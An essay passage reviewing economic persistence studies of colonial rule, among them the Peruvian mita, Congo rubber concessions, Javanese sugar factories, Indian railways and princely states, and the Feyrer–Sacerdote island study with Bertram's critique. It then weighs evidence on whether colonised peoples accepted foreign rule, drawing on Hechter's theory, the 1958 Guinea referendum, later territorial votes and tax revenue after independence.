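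The exempt districts had large colonial estates with an attached labour force, and Dell warns against imagining secure small farmers there. Her 25 per cent figure therefore measures the harm done by one form of colonial exploitation relative to another.

In *The long shadow of history?*, Abad and Maurer (2025) studied 500 indigenous settlements and found that forced labour gravely harmed the communities subject to it, but that the effects later nearly disappeared. According to Fenske and colleagues, migration before independence had eroded the effects on population. Dell measured consumption and height rather than population, so these findings don't refute hers. But if the population had already recovered by the 1820s, any lasting effect must come from something like land and roads, as she argues, rather than from the loss of so many men.

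### Rubber concessions in the Congo

Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero made a similar border comparison in the Congo, where Leopold's regime gave private companies large territories to extract rubber from. Fenske and colleagues report that education, health and living standards are worse today inside the old concessions than just outside them. Village chiefs inside are also more likely to have inherited their position rather than been elected, and Lowes and Montero think this is one way the harm has lasted.

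The comparison leaves out everyone who died. It also understates the total damage if Leopold's rule harmed the people just outside the concessions, who were his subjects too.

Gilley excludes the Free State from colonialism, so he would say that none of this counts against it. But Belgium governed the same territory for 52 years after taking it from Leopold, and people in the old concessions are still worse off than their neighbours. Belgian rule may have improved life both inside and outside the concessions, but neither it nor the Congo's own governments in the six decades since have closed the gap.

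### Sugar factories in Java

Coercion does not always leave a place poorer than its neighbours. Under the Cultivation System, which began in 1830, the Dutch made Javanese villages grow sugar and other export crops for the colonial government. Villagers had to give up land and labour, and much of the profit went to the Dutch treasury. Yet Melissa Dell and Benjamin Olken found that the places where the Dutch put sugar factories are more industrialised today than nearby places that were equally suitable for one.

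The gain came from the sugar factories and transport the Dutch built. Cane starts to lose its sugar soon after cutting, so the factories had to be near the fields. They also needed transport to bring in the cane and take out the sugar. Workers and traders settled around them, which gave other businesses a reason to open there, since the roads and customers were already in place. Economists call this agglomeration, and it can continue long after the original factory has closed. Fenske and colleagues also mention investment in public goods.

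A government that paid its workers could have set off the same process, though it might have built fewer factories because sugar would have cost more to produce. In that case the coercion did contribute to the later gain, but only because the villagers subsidised the factories with unpaid or badly paid work.

The comparison also can't show how much Java gained as a whole, because a factory town may have grown partly by drawing people and trade from nearby places. All the sites were under Dutch rule, so the difference between them shows the effect of a factory, not the effect of Dutch rule.

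### Those who paid and those who gained

Suppose, using invented numbers, that forced cane-growing cost each of 1,000 villagers 10 guilders a year in 1840, and that the town around the factory now makes each of 1,000 descendants 50 guilders a year better off. The total over both generations is positive, but nothing that happened after the villagers died could repay them for their losses. Some families also have no descendants to benefit. Famine killed many people in parts of central Java around 1850, while the system was in force.

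People often make sacrifices for their grandchildren, as a defender of empire could point out, but they decide how much to give up and for whom. Dutch officials did not ask the villagers, and they did not run the system to benefit twenty-first-century Java.

Research that measures only present-day outcomes omits the losses of 1840, so it can find a benefit from a policy that made almost everyone who lived under it worse off. It can also miss past benefits. The famine relief in Bihar in 1873–74 probably saved a great many lives, but its effect would be unlikely to show up in a survey of incomes there today.

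### Railways in India and Ghana

Railways are better evidence for colonial rule than sugar factories, because some of the benefit went to people alive at the time. Dave Donaldson estimated that benefit using colonial records and a model of trade between Indian districts. When a railway lowers the cost of transport, a district can buy goods from wherever they are cheapest and sell what it produces best. In his model, the resulting gain in welfare can be measured by a single number, the share of a district's spending that goes on its own products. The gain from trade rises as that share falls.

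Donaldson found that the railways reduced trade costs and raised rural incomes, as the model predicts. Fenske and colleagues cite other research which found that railways promoted literacy and made districts less vulnerable to famine. Districts that joined the network earlier have higher incomes today, judging by how brightly lit they are at night.

Remi Jedwab and Alexander Moradi divided Ghana into squares of 11 by 11 kilometres and mapped its railways and roads from 1850 to 2000. Squares with railway access produced more cocoa and became more urban, and they stayed more urban after the railways fell out of use. Research on Kenya suggests this was because hospitals and other costly investments were already in the railway towns, and people wanted to live where they expected others to live.

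The towns are weaker evidence of benefit than the trade, because a railway can gather people in one place without making the country richer. Not every line had a lasting effect, either. In northern Nigeria the railway permanently changed development, but in the south it did not, because people there already had good access to ports and cheaper ways to move goods.

Indians also paid for their railways. The government guaranteed British investors a return on many of the lines, usually 5 per cent, and used Indian taxes to make up any shortfall. The benefits to rural incomes may well have been worth the money. But Japan and Thailand got railways without foreign rule, so Donaldson's finding that India gained from railways doesn't show that it needed British rule to get them.

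### British districts and princely states

India offers a more direct test of British government, because researchers can compare directly ruled districts with the princely states. The British tended to annex the more fertile land, so a simple comparison would be misleading. To avoid this problem, Lakshmi Iyer studied annexations under Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856. He refused to let princes without a natural heir adopt one, and annexed several states when their rulers died. Whether a prince died without an heir in those years was largely a matter of luck, so Iyer used it as an instrumental variable for British rule.

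Lakshmi Iyer found in 2010 that the former princely states had better access to schools, health facilities and roads after independence than districts Britain had ruled directly. This counts against the claim that British administrators governed better than the available local rulers. One possible reason is that Britain was more likely to depose bad princes. Those who remained collected more tax and could expect to rule long enough to benefit from investing it. If so, the princes governed well partly because Britain supervised them, and their record doesn't show how they would have governed without that supervision.

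Iyer and Weir later found that some of these differences had faded since 1991, particularly where Indian governments had tried to equalise access to public services.

A newer study by Bharti Nandwani and Punarjit Roychowdhury uses the same accident of history but favours British rule. Batabyal (2026), in *Did British Rule Leave Indian Women Better Off in the Long Run?*, summarises its results, which come from one survey of more than 71,000 women who had ever married and another of more than 126,000 women:

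| Outcome for women | Difference in formerly British districts |
|---|---|
| **Being employed** | about 5 percentage points higher |
| **Travelling alone to markets, clinics or outside the village** | 6 to 8 points higher |
| **Operating their own bank account** | 10 points higher |
| **Experiencing violence from a partner in the past year** | 7 points lower |

These differences are large, given that only about 29 per cent of Indian women were in the labour force in 2021–22 and 26 per cent reported domestic violence. According to Batabyal, the most credible explanations are British laws against widow burning, child marriage and female infanticide, together with the social reform movements of nineteenth-century Bengal and Maharashtra. Nandwani and Roychowdhury could not test either explanation conclusively.

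If the second explanation is right, Indians deserve much of the credit, since Indian reformers led those movements, although they drew on Western ideas. It would also complicate the comparison, because two of the most important states that Dalhousie annexed under his policy, Satara and Nagpur, are now in Maharashtra. If women in Maharashtra fare better for reasons that have little to do with British administration, researchers could mistake a regional difference for an effect of British rule. The policy applied to only a handful of states, so one region can strongly influence the result.

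Women in the formerly British districts are also better educated, which is surprising because Iyer found that those districts had poorer access to schools. That gap in access may have closed by the time of the newer surveys, or changed attitudes may have helped girls get more education even where there were fewer schools. Either way, both studies could be right, and British rule could have been worse for public services but better for women's independence.

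### Islands and the length of colonial rule

The most useful study for a defender of empire is *Colonialism and Modern Income* (Feyrer and Sacerdote, 2006), which uses data on 80 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. It excludes islands larger than 150,000 square kilometres and any that ships could reach from Europe without crossing open ocean. Each extra century as a colony was associated with about 41 per cent higher income per head in 2000, and with lower infant mortality.

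Europeans might have taken the most promising islands first, so Feyrer and Sacerdote used wind as an instrumental variable. Early sailing ships made little headway against the wind, so Europeans visited and colonised some islands much sooner than others. Guam had favourable winds and was on the Spanish route from Mexico to the Philippines, and Spanish ships were stopping there for water by the end of the sixteenth century. Pohnpei, also in the western Pacific, had calm winds and was off the route, and Europeans mostly left it alone. Since ships no longer depend on sails, the winds should affect modern income only through their effect on colonisation.

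Feyrer and Sacerdote (2007) revised the study the next year. The main estimates are coefficients on the logarithm of income, which the authors read directly as percentages. That understates them, because a coefficient of 0.41 means that income is *e* to the power of 0.41, or 1.51, times as high:

| Version | Islands | Simple comparison | Using wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2006** | 80 | 0.41 (51% higher income) | 0.44 (55%) |
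| **2007** | 81 | 0.42 (52%) | 0.67 (95%) |

The wind estimates are imprecise. The first-stage F statistic, a standard measure of how well an instrument predicts the variable it stands for, was only 6.0, and economists usually want at least 10. The 2007 version reports that the result passed a test designed for weak instruments, so it is probably not due to chance. But the estimate rose by half between two versions of the study, so its exact size deserves little weight.

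Years of colonial rule before 1700 had no measurable benefit, and the gain came from later years. The researchers suggest that later colonisers had better institutions to pass on and treated islanders less brutally. Years under American rule were associated with the largest gains, followed by Dutch, British and French rule. Portuguese rule appeared harmful, but that finding rests on two islands.

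In the 2006 version, which adjusts for whether islands were still colonies in 2000, years of colonial rule in the twentieth century did significantly less good than years between 1700 and 1900. Even for islands that remained colonies throughout the twentieth century, the net gain was not clearly different from zero. This is awkward for Gilley, whose period runs from the early nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century.

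#### Whose incomes rose?

The people who are richer today are often not descended from the people Europeans colonised. Feyrer and Sacerdote cite estimates that the Taíno population of Puerto Rico fell from 60,000 to 1,500 within 25 years of Spanish settlement. The number of Chamorros on Guam with no foreign ancestry fell from 12,000 in 1668 to 1,576 in 1742. None of Jamaica's tens of thousands of Arawaks remained when Britain took the island in 1655.

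In the 2007 version, islands where settlers or slaves had replaced the original inhabitants were much richer than islands where they had not, whether the newcomers were white or black. That version gives the income of an entirely native island as "230% lower" than that of an island with no native inhabitants, which is impossible. If this means a difference of 2.3 in the natural logarithm of income, the native island would have about a tenth of the other's income. Part of the apparent benefit of colonial rule may therefore come from replacing one population with another.

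Feyrer and Sacerdote measure only the living standards of people alive now. They acknowledge that Pacific islanders' total welfare since first contact may well be lower than it would otherwise have been, and they think it reasonable to regard colonial rule before 1700 as harmful on balance.

#### Every island was a colony

Feyrer and Sacerdote (2009) state another limit in the published version. Their finding is "conditional on being colonized at all", because every island in the data spent some time under colonial rule. A trial in which every patient took a drug for one to ten weeks might show that ten weeks worked better than one. It would not show that ten weeks was better than no drug, since a short course could be worse than none. Similarly, a brief colonial period might have brought new diseases and the loss of land without much of the later investment.

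Even so, the study comes closer than most persistence research to comparing colonial rule with self-rule. An island that Europeans colonised in 1850 instead of 1750 spent the century in between outside their control. If the estimates are right, islands colonised later are poorer today than those colonised earlier.

The pattern does not hold within British India, where Kapur and Kim found that districts with a longer history of British rule performed worse economically. India is a more relevant case than the islands for most people who lived under colonial rule, since half of the islands in the study have fewer than about 14,000 inhabitants.

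### Bertram's criticisms of the islands study

The economist Geoff Bertram, who specialises in small islands, found serious mistakes in the 2006 data. His *Reappraising the Legacy of Colonialism* (2007) points out that the data gave Mayotte in the Indian Ocean, Futuna in the Pacific and the French half of St Martin in the Caribbean exactly the same income, $21,776 per head. The usual figures for Mayotte and Futuna are between $2,000 and $4,000. The data also put income on the main island of American Samoa at $34,364 per head, when the usual figure is about $5,000.

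The colonial histories were also wrong. The data gave the Cook Islands, which supply ten of the 80 observations, only 13 years as a colony, although New Zealand ruled them from 1901 to 1965. The 13 years match the earlier British protectorate, so the authors seem to have left out New Zealand's rule. Bertram also asks how they chose these 80 islands, when the United Nations directory they started from includes 327 inhabited ones. The missing islands include New Zealand's own, which have a short colonial history and a high income, and Cape Verde and São Tomé, which have long colonial histories and low incomes. Including any of them would have weakened the result.

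Bertram thinks errors in the data may also have helped create the result, but some probably worked against it. Mayotte, Futuna and American Samoa came under Western rule in the 1840s or later, so their colonial histories are shorter than the average of 218 years. Errors that make such islands look rich would weaken a link between long colonial rule and high income. Other errors would strengthen the link, such as the entry for Tristan da Cunha, a tiny settlement in the South Atlantic, which lists 400 years as a colony and an implausible income of $24,514.

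The 2007 version corrected the history of Niue, which had been listed as a colony for only one year, and the simple estimate hardly changed. But 11 islands were still listed with fewer than 15 years of colonial rule, which suggests that the figure for the Cook Islands was still 13. In *Reappraising the Legacy of Colonialism*, a reply to Bertram, Feyrer and Sacerdote (2007) defended islands as useful for studying income differences between countries.

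Bertram offers another reason why a long colonial history might go with a high income. Former colonial powers may give more aid to islands they held for longer, and islanders who learned the coloniser's language can migrate to its country and send money home. He and others had already found that small islands with constitutional links to a rich country tend to be richer than independent ones. If this is the explanation, the benefit comes from a continuing relationship with a rich country, which an island can have without being ruled by it. Cook Islanders, for example, have governed themselves since 1965 while keeping New Zealand citizenship.

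Despite all this, Bertram considers the study an important contribution. He thinks the best support for it comes from a separate sample of mainland countries, in which each century of colonial rule was also associated with about 40 per cent higher income. That support is weaker than it looks, because the mainland countries with the longest colonial histories are mostly in Latin America, where Spanish rule began in the sixteenth century, and those with the shortest are mostly in Africa. The sample would therefore show a link between long colonial rule and income even if something other than colonial rule made Latin America richer than Africa. Much of Latin America's extra time under colonial rule was also under Spain before 1700, and such years brought no gain on the islands.

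### Neighbouring places and missing centuries

The most serious general problem with persistence research is that neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. If incomes in a country rise gradually from south to north, any colonial policy that was more common in the south will appear to have made people poorer. Counting every village as a separate piece of evidence then makes the result look far more certain than it is.

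Kelly (2020), in *Understanding Persistence*, applied three basic checks for geographical patterns in the data to 25 studies in leading journals, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, propose a further test, which replaces the historical policy with random noise that varies across the map in a similar way. If the noise predicts modern outcomes about as well as the policy did, the original finding deserves little confidence. Fenske and colleagues reply that the problem affects any research that uses geographical data and that there are several ways to correct for it. That is a fair defence of the method, but not of studies that made no such correction.

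The historian Gareth Austin objects that many of these studies compress history, for example by linking population density in 1500 directly to income in 1995. Events in between can change what a result means. Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer found that Indian districts where the British had collected land tax through landlords fell behind other districts in public goods only after the British left, when class conflict made it harder for them to claim a share of public investment. In Cameroon, differences in schooling between the formerly British and formerly French areas have disappeared and returned as governments changed their education policies. Dell's work on Peru is more convincing than most because she followed land, literacy and schooling through records from 1689, 1876 and 1940.

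Colonial policies also often leave no lasting effect. In Canada, wages were lower under a semi-feudal system of landholding but recovered within two decades of its abolition. William Summerhill found no link between slavery and long-run development in São Paulo, although other researchers found that slavery predicts poverty in Colombia today. Sometimes the effect reverses. After Libya expelled its Italian settlers, the areas they had farmed commercially went back to traditional crops and are now less commercial than others. Journals may be less willing to publish findings of no effect, so the published research probably overstates the effects of colonial history.

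Most of these studies compare one colonial policy with another, so, like the settler-mortality study, they cannot show whether colonial rule itself left people better or worse off. Dell would have found the same 25 per cent gap whether Spanish rule had left both sides of the mita boundary 30 per cent poorer or 30 per cent richer than they would have been under their own rulers.

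## Whether colonised peoples accepted foreign rule

If colonised people accepted foreign rule, that would be some evidence that they gained from it. Their acceptance might also answer the moral objection to imposed rule, since Wong grants that real consent could remove the wrong. A persistence study can measure the income gap across an old boundary, but not what people on either side thought of their government.

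Social scientists call this acceptance subjective legitimacy, the degree to which people regard the government ruling them as rightful. Because it concerns attitudes, researchers can in principle measure it.

### Hechter's theory of alien rule

Michael Hechter, the sociologist on whom Biggar draws, uses "alien rule" for any government by people from outside the governed community, colonial or not. In *Alien Rule* (2013), he argues that outsiders can become legitimate if they govern both effectively and fairly. Effective rulers give people access to a growing economy and plenty of public goods that suit their culture. Fair rulers follow just procedures. A governor who builds roads but lets settlers escape trial for beating their servants is effective but not fair.

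One of Hechter's cases is the medieval Republic of Genoa, where rival clans had fought for control of the city. From the 1190s the Genoese hired a nobleman from elsewhere, called a *podestà*, to govern them, usually for a year. He had no family in the city to favour, and he had good reason to be fair because the Genoese paid him and audited his conduct before he left. Genoa shows that people can accept a foreign ruler, but the Genoese chose theirs and could replace him, which colonial subjects could not do.

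Taiwan and Korea, which Japan ruled until 1945, are a closer test. *Resistance to alien rule in Taiwan and Korea* (2009), which Hechter wrote with two colleagues, tries to explain why nationalists resisted more in Korea than in Taiwan. It concludes that resistance was weaker where government was fairer and local elites had more opportunities under the new rulers.

The finding about fairness supports Gilley's argument, since it suggests that colonial subjects judged their rulers partly by performance. The finding about elites supports it less, because if Japan gave the likely leaders of a revolt good jobs, there might be no revolt even if most Taiwanese wanted one. Korea had also been a kingdom of its own for centuries, while Taiwan had been a Chinese province, so Koreans had more reason to resist however well Japan governed.

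Gilley cites Hechter as showing that alien rule "has often been legitimate in world history". In Cato Unbound's *Foreign Rule and Colonial Fictions* (2017), Taylor replies that Hechter offers three examples of legitimate alien rule from seven centuries, and writes that alien rule "typically is disastrous". Hechter also thinks that rulers under classical colonialism usually had little or no incentive to rule well.

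Gilley answers that Hechter's book is a work of theory, so its few examples can't settle how common legitimate colonial rule was. That is right, but it means the book can't support "often" either. Gilley adds that two of the three examples were British colonialism, in Hong Kong and Shanghai. The Shanghai example is the Chinese Maritime Customs Service, a largely British-run agency that worked for successive Chinese governments and, according to *Breaking with the Past*, collected between a third and a half of their central revenue. It was not a colony, but China did not simply choose it either. Ante Blog's *Legal Order from Disorder* notes that its survival depended on China's treaties with foreign powers.

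Hechter later helped test whether being foreign is a disadvantage in itself. *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* (Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment with American and Israeli students that separated a ruler's foreignness from other characteristics. The students complied less with foreign rulers than with native ones, and giving the foreign rulers the power to punish did not close the gap. A game among students is very different from colonial rule in Nigeria, but if the result holds more widely, a foreign government has to perform better than a local one to win the same acceptance.

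### Schools, armies and migration

Gilley argues that people showed their acceptance of colonial rule by using its schools and police, joining its armies and moving towards its centres. He also argues that colonial governments could not have lasted with so few troops unless their subjects had accepted them.

People may use a service because it is useful, obey an order because refusing is dangerous, or prefer one ruler to a worse one while wanting neither. Authorising a government goes further, because people must agree that it may rule when they could have refused.

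Parents' decision to send a child to a colonial school is better evidence that they valued the schooling than that they accepted foreign rule. Colonial schools led to jobs as clerks and teachers, and they also educated many of the nationalists who later demanded independence. The use of colonial courts and police is even weaker evidence of acceptance. A colonial government usually claimed the final say over serious crimes, so someone who reported a murder to its police may have had nowhere else to go. Wong argues more generally that benefiting from colonial rule is not the same as consenting to it.

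Enlistment looks more like loyalty, because soldiers risk their lives. Gilley quotes Sir Alan Burns, governor of the Gold Coast during the Second World War, who said little would have stopped the inhabitants if they had wished to "push us into the sea". Instead, thousands joined the army and gave money to war funds. Burns called this "curious conduct for people tired of British rule".

Later events in the same colony count against his reading. In February 1948, police fired on former soldiers marching to the governor's residence with a petition, and killed three. Three years later, a party demanding immediate self-government won 34 of the 38 elected seats while its leader, Kwame Nkrumah, was in prison. People could support Britain against Germany, or enlist for the pay, without wanting Britain to govern them.

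The size of a colonial army is weak evidence of consent where the state could take men by force. France conscripted men in West Africa and also collected a tax on each person. In *Enforcing Colonial Rule*, Cogneau and Mo (2024) found that the authorities eased both demands in times of general crisis but largely ignored local droughts and collapses in crop prices. They conclude that these colonial states were able to enforce their authority.

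Migration is better evidence, because moving is difficult and people usually have some choice about where to go. Hong Kong is the clearest example. Its population was well under a million at the end of the Japanese occupation in 1945 and over two million by the early 1950s. Some of the arrivals were former residents coming home, but a great many were leaving China during its civil war and under its new Communist government, and they plainly preferred living under British rule to staying there.

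Other migrations are harder to count in favour of colonial rule. Between the wars, many people fled forced labour and conscription in French West Africa for the Gold Coast, which was also under colonial rule. In East Africa, taxes and the loss of land pushed men towards the towns. Gilley would need to separate these migrants from people who moved because they liked how the colony was run.

### Small garrisons

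Gilley's argument relies most on the small size of colonial forces. He admits that nobody has good measurements of how legitimate colonial rule was, but says that a "trifling" presence, with mostly local staff, is "ipso facto evidence of its legitimacy". He thinks critics must then find evidence that it was not legitimate.

A small colonial force does not show that people accepted foreign rule, because small forces can control large populations that hate them. Around 1800, enslaved people in Jamaica outnumbered whites by roughly ten to one, but this does not mean they accepted slavery. Rebels need to act together. Even if nine people in ten want a governor removed, each may stay at home for fear of being the only one to protest. They also know that the government can send more troops, and they may remember how the last revolt was punished.

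Colonial governments could also keep the peace by demanding little. *Decolonization and Fiscal Capacity* (Dharmapala and Suesse, 2024) points out that early colonial governments in Africa often overestimated how much tax people could pay, and faced revolts as a result. Examples include the Hut Tax War in Sierra Leone in 1898, a revolt in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1916–17 and the Aba Women's War in southeastern Nigeria in 1929. By the late interwar years, most governments had settled for moderate taxes and light enforcement. Revolts became much rarer, even though the governments' power to repress them had not grown.

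In some places, people may have accepted colonial rule because its taxes were moderate, which a defender could call part of good government. But the history is also consistent with people putting up with a government only as long as it asked for little, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the garrison.

### Klein's objection and what colonial subjects said

Martin Klein grants that most employees of colonial states were Africans, but says that they had interests of their own and did not necessarily work there out of affection for their rulers. Gilley replies that legitimacy has nothing to do with affection. He says that people should love their families and their gods, but need only regard their rulers as rightful.

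That is a good answer to the word "affection" but not to Klein's main point about interests. Gilley insists that legitimacy rests on ideas of fairness and is wholly different from self-interest. Yet in the same passage he describes colonial rulers as legitimate because Africans found them "the preferable alternative compared to other feasible options". A clerk who works for the government because it pays better than farming fits that description, but he may not think the government is fair. Gilley's evidence mostly shows preference, but his conclusion requires people to have believed that the rulers were entitled to rule.

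However, he fairly complains that some of his critics make acceptance impossible to show, either by defining colonialism as illegitimate rule or by treating every favourable remark by a colonial subject as the product of a colonised mind. Some subjects did welcome colonial rule, and their reasons should be considered.

Gilley cites a woman from the Habe, a Hausa group in what is now northern Nigeria, who remembered the arrival of the British. "We Habe wanted them to come," she said, while their Fulani rulers did not. The Fulani state depended on slavery, which would explain the difference. B. R. Ambedkar, the leader of India's untouchables, said that the untouchables had welcomed the British as "deliverers" from oppression by orthodox Hindus. Quillette repeats this passage from Biggar's book.

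Ambedkar said this in London in 1930, at a conference on India's future constitution. In the same speech he complained that the British had done nothing to end untouchability, and joined the demand to replace their government with one answerable to the people. He could consistently think that British rule had been better than what came before it and that it should now end. His example shows why colonised peoples rarely had a single opinion of foreign rule, since the same conquest could humiliate some groups and free others.

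Patrice Lumumba, the first prime minister of independent Congo, is a more disputed witness. In a book he wrote in 1956–57, he praised Belgium for "restoring our human dignity", but in his independence day speech in 1960 he called Belgian rule "humiliating slavery". Taylor doubts that the book gave his true views. Gilley replies that no evidence supports this doubt, and that Lumumba had been a postal clerk and a moderate who believed in gradual reform. But Lumumba wrote the book in a Belgian colonial prison and hoped to publish it in Belgium, so he may not have written freely. Even if he meant the praise, he had changed his mind by 1960.

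Gilley also notes that Lumumba's party won only 24 per cent of the seats in the 1960 election, and Klein agrees that African nationalists often lacked mass support. But Belgium had already agreed to leave, and voters were choosing among Congolese parties to replace it, so the result doesn't show support for Belgium.

### Guinea's vote in 1958

A vote is better evidence than behaviour because voters answer the question directly. In September 1958 France held a referendum on a new constitution in its African territories. A territory that voted yes would govern its own internal affairs within a French Community, and one that voted no would become independent at once. Charles de Gaulle, then France's prime minister, visited Guinea's capital that August. Sékou Touré, the territory's leading politician, said in a speech during the visit that Guineans preferred poverty in freedom to riches in slavery.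 De Gaulle replied that France would not obstruct independence but that there would be consequences.

About 95 per cent of Guinea's voters voted no, and the country became independent on 2 October. France ended its financial aid and recalled nearly all of its administrators, teachers, doctors and technicians within weeks. Departing officials took files and equipment and destroyed some of what they could not take. Guinea also lost its privileged access to the French market.

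Touré's party was well organised and dominated the territory, so the margin may exaggerate how united Guineans were. But the result is stronger evidence than an ordinary vote for independence, because the announced penalty gave people a material reason to vote the other way. Gilley recommends deferring to the judgement of those who lived under colonial rule, and in Guinea they judged that self-government was worth the loss of French support.

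Every other French territory in sub-Saharan Africa voted yes, which is some evidence that people there accepted French rule. The penalty for voting no weakens this evidence, since voters may have said yes to keep their aid, just as it strengthens the evidence from Guinea. In Niger, the head of the local government campaigned for a no, but the French governor worked against him, and fewer than two in five registered voters took part. The yes voters were also not endorsing colonial rule as it had been, because the constitution offered them a good deal of self-government. Almost all of these territories had become independent anyway by the end of 1960.

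### Votes to remain

Some territories have had the chance to leave or to govern themselves, and have not taken it:

| Territory | Year | Vote for independence or self-government | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bermuda** | 1995 | 26% | Stayed British |
| **Tokelau** | 2006 | 60% | Below the two-thirds required |
| **Tokelau** | 2007 | 64% | 16 votes below the two-thirds required |
| **New Caledonia** | 2018 | 43% | Stayed French |
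| **New Caledonia** | 2020 | 47% | Stayed French |
| **New Caledonia** | 2021 | 3.5% | Stayed French, after a boycott |

New Zealand has administered Tokelau, a group of three Pacific atolls with about 1,500 inhabitants, since the 1920s. Tokelauans voted in 2006 and 2007 on whether to govern themselves in free association with New Zealand, as the Cook Islands do. New Zealand had promised to continue supporting them and to let them keep their citizenship, so unlike Guineans they faced no penalty for choosing change. They voted for self-government by 349 to 232 in 2006 and by 446 to 246 in 2007.

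A clear majority therefore wanted self-government both times. Tokelau kept its old status because its own leaders had agreed that such a large change needed two thirds of the vote. That rule is reasonable for a small community, where a narrow win could leave neighbours bitterly divided.

Bermuda voted to remain a British territory by almost three to one. It was one of the richest places in the world, and many voters may have feared that independence would reduce their incomes. A defender of colonial rule might conclude that self-determination matters less than its supporters claim, because people will give it up for prosperity.

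But self-determination is a people's right to choose its political status, and independence is only one option. Bermudians exercised that right when they chose to stay, just as they would have by voting for independence. Their choice does not show that a state may rule people without their consent, any more than someone freely accepting a job shows that employers may force people to work for them. UN Resolution 1541 recognises free association or integration with another state, as well as independence, as full self-government.

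Prosperity can be a good reason for a people to choose foreign rule. But Britain is entitled to keep governing Bermuda because Bermudians voted for it in 1995, and high incomes could not have replaced that vote. The choice also has to remain open, so that Bermudians, unlike colonial subjects, can remove their rulers by voting again. The 1995 vote can't authorise what Britain did in Bermuda in 1800, when most of the island's people had no say and many were slaves.

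A referendum can fail to settle whether people accept foreign rule, as New Caledonia's did in 2021. Parties representing many of the indigenous Kanak people asked France to postpone the vote because their communities were mourning deaths from Covid-19. France went ahead, the parties called a boycott, and turnout fell to 44 per cent, from 86 per cent in 2020. The 96.5 per cent vote to stay with France is therefore much weaker evidence of acceptance than the 53 per cent vote in 2020.

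### Taxes before and after independence

Most colonised peoples never had a referendum on colonial rule, so researchers have looked for indirect signs of what they thought of it. In *Decolonization, Legitimacy and Fiscal Capacity*, Dharmapala and Suesse (2025) look at taxes. They reason that people resist paying a government they think has no right to the money, so a government should find it easier to collect taxes once its people accept it.

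They studied taxes that are hard to collect, such as income tax and broad taxes on consumption. They left out import duties and mining royalties, which even a weak state can collect at a port or a mine. Their measure is the number of days an urban worker would have to work to earn the average tax per person:

fiscal capacity = (revenue from hard-to-collect taxes ÷ population) ÷ daily urban wage

The study compares each African country before and after independence with the remaining colonies. It stops in 1970, so Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau, which Portugal held until the mid-1970s, can serve as the comparison group throughout. This design, called an event study, shows that the two groups were not already diverging before independence. Revenue in the new states began to pull ahead about five or six years after independence. After ten years the gap was six to seven days' wages, compared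 with average revenue of about eight days' wages just before independence.

The increase does not appear to come from democracy. Most countries did not become much more democratic at independence, and revenue did not rise more in those that did. Dharmapala and Suesse also rule out better public services, and argue that the new governments could collect more because people thought them more legitimate. In their model, a person pays tax when

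*p* ≥ *t* × (1 + *γ*(1 − *s*))

Here *t* is the tax rate and *p* is the share of hidden income that a tax evader can expect to lose. The government's legitimacy, from 0 to 1, is *s*, and *γ* is how much the taxpayer cares about it. Suppose *p* is 30 per cent and *γ* is 0.5. People will then pay a tax of up to 30 per cent to a fully legitimate government, but only up to 20 per cent to one with no legitimacy. To collect more, the illegitimate government has to spend more on enforcement, which a poor colony could rarely afford.

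If this explanation is right, it undermines Gilley's assumption that colonial rule was "highly legitimate" unless someone proves otherwise. African taxpayers would have been noticeably less willing to support colonial governments than the ones that replaced them. It would also mean that colonial governments kept their garrisons small by not asking for much.

But the study measures tax revenue, not opinions. Critics who deny that paying tax to a colonial governor shows consent can't treat higher payments to his successor as proof of consent. New governments might have collected more because they wanted to build more, or because their officials knew more about where people hid their income. The delay also needs explaining, since enthusiasm for the new governments was presumably greatest at independence. Dharmapala and Suesse attribute the delay to the years it takes to build a tax administration,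 which is plausible.

The evidence about rulers' ethnicity is less convincing. The 2024 draft found no stronger effect where the new leaders were more ethnically representative of their populations. A later summary for Austaxpolicy reports that the change in representativeness at independence explains much of the effect. That change usually meant replacing a European ruler with an African one, which happened almost everywhere, so it is hard to separate from everything else that independence changed.

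The comparison group is also a concern, because all three Portuguese colonies were at war for much of the 1960s and wages in Angola rose fast after Portugal abolished forced labour in 1961. The study divides revenue by wages, so higher wages in the comparison group would make the independent countries look better at raising taxes. But the result holds after accounting for forced labour and armed conflict, and when using other comparison groups, so the choice of comparison group probably doesn't fully explain it.

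In earlier research, Lee and Paine detected no shift in revenue growth after independence, but they lacked the newer data, which adjust for prices and wages. Albers, Jerven and Suesse, who assembled those data for *Fiscal State in Africa*, had noted that the growth of the 1960s coincided with a wave of democratisation, but the later study rejects democratisation as the explanation.

Researchers have surveyed South Africans about their willingness to pay taxes since 1982, providing direct evidence that the rest of the continent lacks. Under white minority rule, Black South Africans were less willing to pay than white South Africans. Their willingness rose sharply in the first survey after Nelson Mandela's election in 1994, then began falling again.

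## Whether foreign rule is justified when the alternative is misrule at home

People who live under a dictator do not govern themselves, so a foreign ruler can't take self-government away from them. This is the hardest case for objections to colonial rule based on self-determination. Many of the peoples Europeans colonised were in this position, with kings they could not remove and some members who were slaves.

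Friedman argues that people's freedom depends on how far their rulers respect their rights, not on where those rulers live. He points out that new states that became dictatorships were still independent. South Africa, one of his examples, became fully independent of Britain in 1931 and introduced apartheid in 1948. Most South Africans could not vote either before or after independence.

### Tyranny, rescue and catastrophe

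One reply is that even if a tyrant has no right to rule, that doesn't give a foreign power the right. If a gang has seized a house, the neighbours may have good reason to drive it out, but they don't then own the house. Ypi, whom Weltman quotes, accepts that we can condemn an oppressive state at home "for the same reasons we condemn colonialism".

That may be so, but it doesn't help people choose between two rulers who both lack a right to rule. Weltman adapts his example of starving Afghans who take over part of Colorado. He supposes that Colorado's government had been committing genocide against its Indigenous inhabitants, and that the Afghans protected them. The Afghans would have no better title to Colorado than before, but he thinks the takeover would seem less objectionable.

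Another reply is that outsiders may rescue people from misrule but may not govern them. A neighbour who breaks down a door to stop an assault may not then move in. The temporary outside government that Stilz allows after a justified war fits this view. As Weltman describes it, the outsiders have permission to keep order but no full right to rule, and they must work towards handing over power. Weltman objects that the permission lasts until the people "become capable of establishing a decent domestic regime", which is what colonial governments said they were waiting for. This condition also brings back the test of readiness that Resolution 1514 rejected. The permission would be safer if someone other than the occupier decided when it ended.

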